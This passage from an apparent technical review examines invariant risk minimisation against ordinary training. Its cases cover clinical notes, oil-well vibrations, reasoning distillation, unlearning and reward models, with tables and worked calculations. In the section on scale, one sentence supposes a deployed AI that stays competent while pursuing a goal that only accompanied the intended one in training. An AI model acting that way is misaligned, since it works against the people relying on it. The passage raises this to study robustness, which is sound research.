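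The frozen encoder probably made the task easier for IRM. Memorising the training labels is one of the main ways a model can avoid the IRM penalty, but a linear layer with a few hundred or a few thousand weights cannot memorise tens of thousands of noisy labels. Results could be worse when all of a language model's weights are trained.

### When the data source predicts the label

Hospitals often pool clinical notes from several sites. If one site collects notes mainly from patients with drug problems, a model can learn to recognise the site's style and use it to predict drug abuse. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing methods perform when the link between site and label changes after training.

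In their training data, the positive label occurs in about 20% of cases from one source and 80% from the other. The main test swaps these rates but keeps the overall mix of labels and sources the same. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group of cases the model handles worst. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random settings, chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and repeated the training with five seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the swapped test.

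| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Domain-adversarial network | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

IRM's advantage over ERM was within the variation between runs. Downsampling, which throws away cases until every combination of source and label is equally common, did better than all the invariance methods. On mortality, no method reached 0.5 for the worst group.

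The theory gives a reason for IRM's poor showing. Suppose a symptom matches the label in 90% of cases at both sites. At the site where 20% of patients are positive, a patient with the symptom is positive with probability

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx0.69.$$

At the site where 80% are positive, the same calculation gives 0.97. The symptom is a perfectly stable sign of the condition, but it fails IRM's test because the two sites have different base rates. Tan and colleagues show that robustness in their setting requires predictions to be independent of the source once the label is known, the same requirement that Behnam and Wang use when the label causes the inputs. Balancing the data makes the base rates equal, which removes the conflict with IRM's test. This also helps explain the better results on film genres in the November 2026 study, where the label causes the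 text but the classes were equally common in every environment.

ERM's worst-group accuracy on the swapped data stayed low throughout training, so even choosing a checkpoint using the test data would not have produced a good model. Accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on swapped data either. Gradually varying the source–label link in the test data was a more useful check. Worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' positive rates, with $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.97. A hospital could therefore estimate before deployment how fast a model will deteriorate as the link changes. The experiments cover only two sources and two labels, with one strength and direction of the link in training.

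### Predicting vibrations in new oil wells

Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, use drilling data from real wells as the environments, without an artificially inserted shortcut. They predict the severity of stick-slip, a damaging vibration in which the drill bit repeatedly stops and then spins too fast. Sensors near the bit can measure it but are expensive, so the model instead receives 60 seconds of measurements from the surface.

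The researchers trained on six wells and tested on three others from different fields. They compared a baseline network with IRM and with adversarial domain generalisation, in which a second network is trained to identify the well from the features. The error measure first aligns the predicted and true curves in time. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Test well | Baseline | IRM | Adversarial | Baseline after fine-tuning on the well |
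|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

On average, IRM lowered the error by 8.4% and adversarial training by 10.9%. The researchers also report detecting severe vibrations about 60% of the time, against 20% for the baseline. IRM was slightly better than adversarial training on the first well and worse on the other two. These results are too limited to rank the two methods, because they cover only three wells and don't include the spread between runs.

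The improvement over the baseline may have come from a larger network rather than from the penalties. Both IRM and the adversarial model have several additional layers between the features and the prediction, whereas the baseline has a single output layer. A fairer control would be the larger network trained with the penalty set to zero. The researchers also tuned the architecture on the adversarial model, which may have favoured that model over IRM.

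The last column of the table shows an alternative to invariance training. Yahia and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline on the first 10% of labelled data from each test well, which took about a minute and a half. The fine-tuned baseline had a lower error than either invariance method on the first two wells. Where a few labels from the new environment can be obtained, fine-tuning on them may work better than training with an invariance penalty.

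### Teaching small models to reason

Distillation trains a small language model on the worked solutions of a larger one. The small model may learn the vocabulary of a subject instead of the logic of the argument. To counter this, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, built environments by using GPT-4.5 to rewrite each problem in four versions (mathematical, medical, legal and scientific) with the same logical structure. They then trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the solutions.

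The method compares the gradients from the four versions of a problem. If $V_d$ is the variance of the gradient for parameter $d$ across versions, training multiplies the average gradient by $\exp(-\tau V_d)$, with $\tau=0.5$. Gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have zero variance, so the update is unchanged. Gradients of 3, −1, 3 and −1 have the same average but a variance of 4, so the update shrinks to 14% of its size. The method measures disagreement in every parameter, whereas IRMv1 tests one number per environment.

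The table gives accuracy on problems from unfamiliar domains in three reasoning benchmarks. The last three rows come from an experiment that removed parts of the method.

| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, four domains | 65.1% | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| IRM, four domains | 69.1% | 64.3% | 72.7% |
| Gradient alignment, one domain | 65.8% | 61.9% | 70.9% |
| Plain average of the gradients, four domains | 75.1% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
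| Gradient alignment, four domains | 79.4% | 74.8% | 82.1% |

IRM scored two to four points higher than ERM but took 65% longer to train per epoch. Averaging the gradients of four equally common domains is essentially ERM, yet the run described that way scored eight to ten points higher than the ERM baseline and about six points higher than IRM. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the ERM baseline was poorly tuned, IRM may have had no real advantage. Masking's four-point gain over plain averaging is better supported, because those two runs otherwise use the same method.

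In the same experiments, accuracy on ARB rose from 79.4% to 89.2% when different versions of the same problem appeared in both training and test data. This was higher than the 88.7% of GPT-4.5, the teacher. A test problem is therefore not new if it differs from a training problem only in its subject.

### Unlearning and reward models

Machine unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained language model, but later fine-tuning on harmless data can bring it back. One way to apply IRM to this problem is to treat several fine-tuning datasets as environments and add IRMv1's penalty for each one during unlearning. The aim is a model that fine-tuning on these datasets would hardly change.

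A first-order calculation shows how far that could work. Let $R_{\mathrm{f}}$ be the loss on the knowledge that the model should forget, and $R_{\mathrm{t}}$ the loss on a fine-tuning dataset. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the second loss changes the first by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla R_{\mathrm{f}}\cdot\nabla R_{\mathrm{t}}.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, fine-tuning lowers $R_{\mathrm{f}}$ and the knowledge returns. IRMv1's penalty makes $R_{\mathrm{t}}$ insensitive to the scale of the model's outputs, which restricts only one direction among billions. The penalty may still help in practice, but a convincing test would require fine-tuning the model for many steps on datasets not used in unlearning.

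Reward models are a second candidate. They learn from people's choices between two answers, and a language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Suppose one group of annotators prefers the longer answer 80% of the time and another group prefers it 60% of the time. In the usual logistic model, the best coefficient for being longer is 1.39 in the first group and 0.41 in the second, so length fails IRM's test. If every group preferred longer answers equally often, length would pass, even if it had little to do with quality. Training against the reward model makes this mistake more serious, because it pushes the language model towards answers longer than any in the comparisons.

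### Would more data and larger models be enough?

Language models learn mostly by ERM on enormous collections of text, so the weaknesses of ERM may affect them too. Such a model might predict well and still be causally confused, with the wrong picture of what causes what. In Example 1 with $\sigma^2=10$, someone who observes that $X_2$ is 10 should expect $Y$ to be about 9.5, but someone who sets $X_2$ to 10 should expect $Y$ to average 0, because $X_2$ is only a measurement of $Y$ and changing it does not change $Y$. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of 9.5 more precise without revealing this difference.

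This matters more once people use a predictor to make decisions, because its actions create situations that the training data did not contain. Correlations that were harmless in prediction can then fail. The system might become incompetent, or it might remain competent but work towards something that only accompanied the intended goal in training, which would be more dangerous.

The main reply is that broad data contain many situations where a spurious correlation does not hold. Example 1 partly supports this. Suppose a share of the training data comes from environments where the effect is reversed, and nothing in the input identifies them. The table shows what ERM learns at $\sigma^2=10$.

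| Share of reversed data | ERM's weight on $X_1$ | ERM's weight on $X_2$ | Error in a reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 70 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 34 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary training finds the causal rule without any penalty when the mix is even, and gets about halfway to it with 10%. The result depends on the balance of the data, so a larger sample with the same 10% would not change it. A larger model wouldn't help either, unless the input contained some clue to the environment. Text often contains such clues, and a model that can use them may learn when each correlation applies.

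Text also contains explanations of cause and effect, reports of experiments, and records of what people did and what followed. People learn most of their science from books, so a model could in principle learn causal facts the same way. It is less clear that a model that can state such a fact will rely on it when making an unrelated prediction.

The evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues' clinical models relied on the data source throughout training, and in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* an ERM classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 57% when the actors' names became misleading. But Cheng and colleagues found that training on four domains with plain averaging gave accuracy about eight points higher than training on one domain with gradient alignment, so variety helped without any invariance method. However, their separate ERM baseline, trained on all four domains, was only about one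 point better than a similar model trained without the rewritten problems.

There is less direct evidence about scale. On ARB, GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 points lower on the unfamiliar domains than on the familiar ones, while the Llama 2 model trained with ERM scored 10.2 points lower. But the split was designed around the Llama 2 model's training data, and GPT-4.5 may have seen plenty of text from both groups of domains. A clean test would train large models of several sizes on the same data, with a known correlation that reverses only after training.
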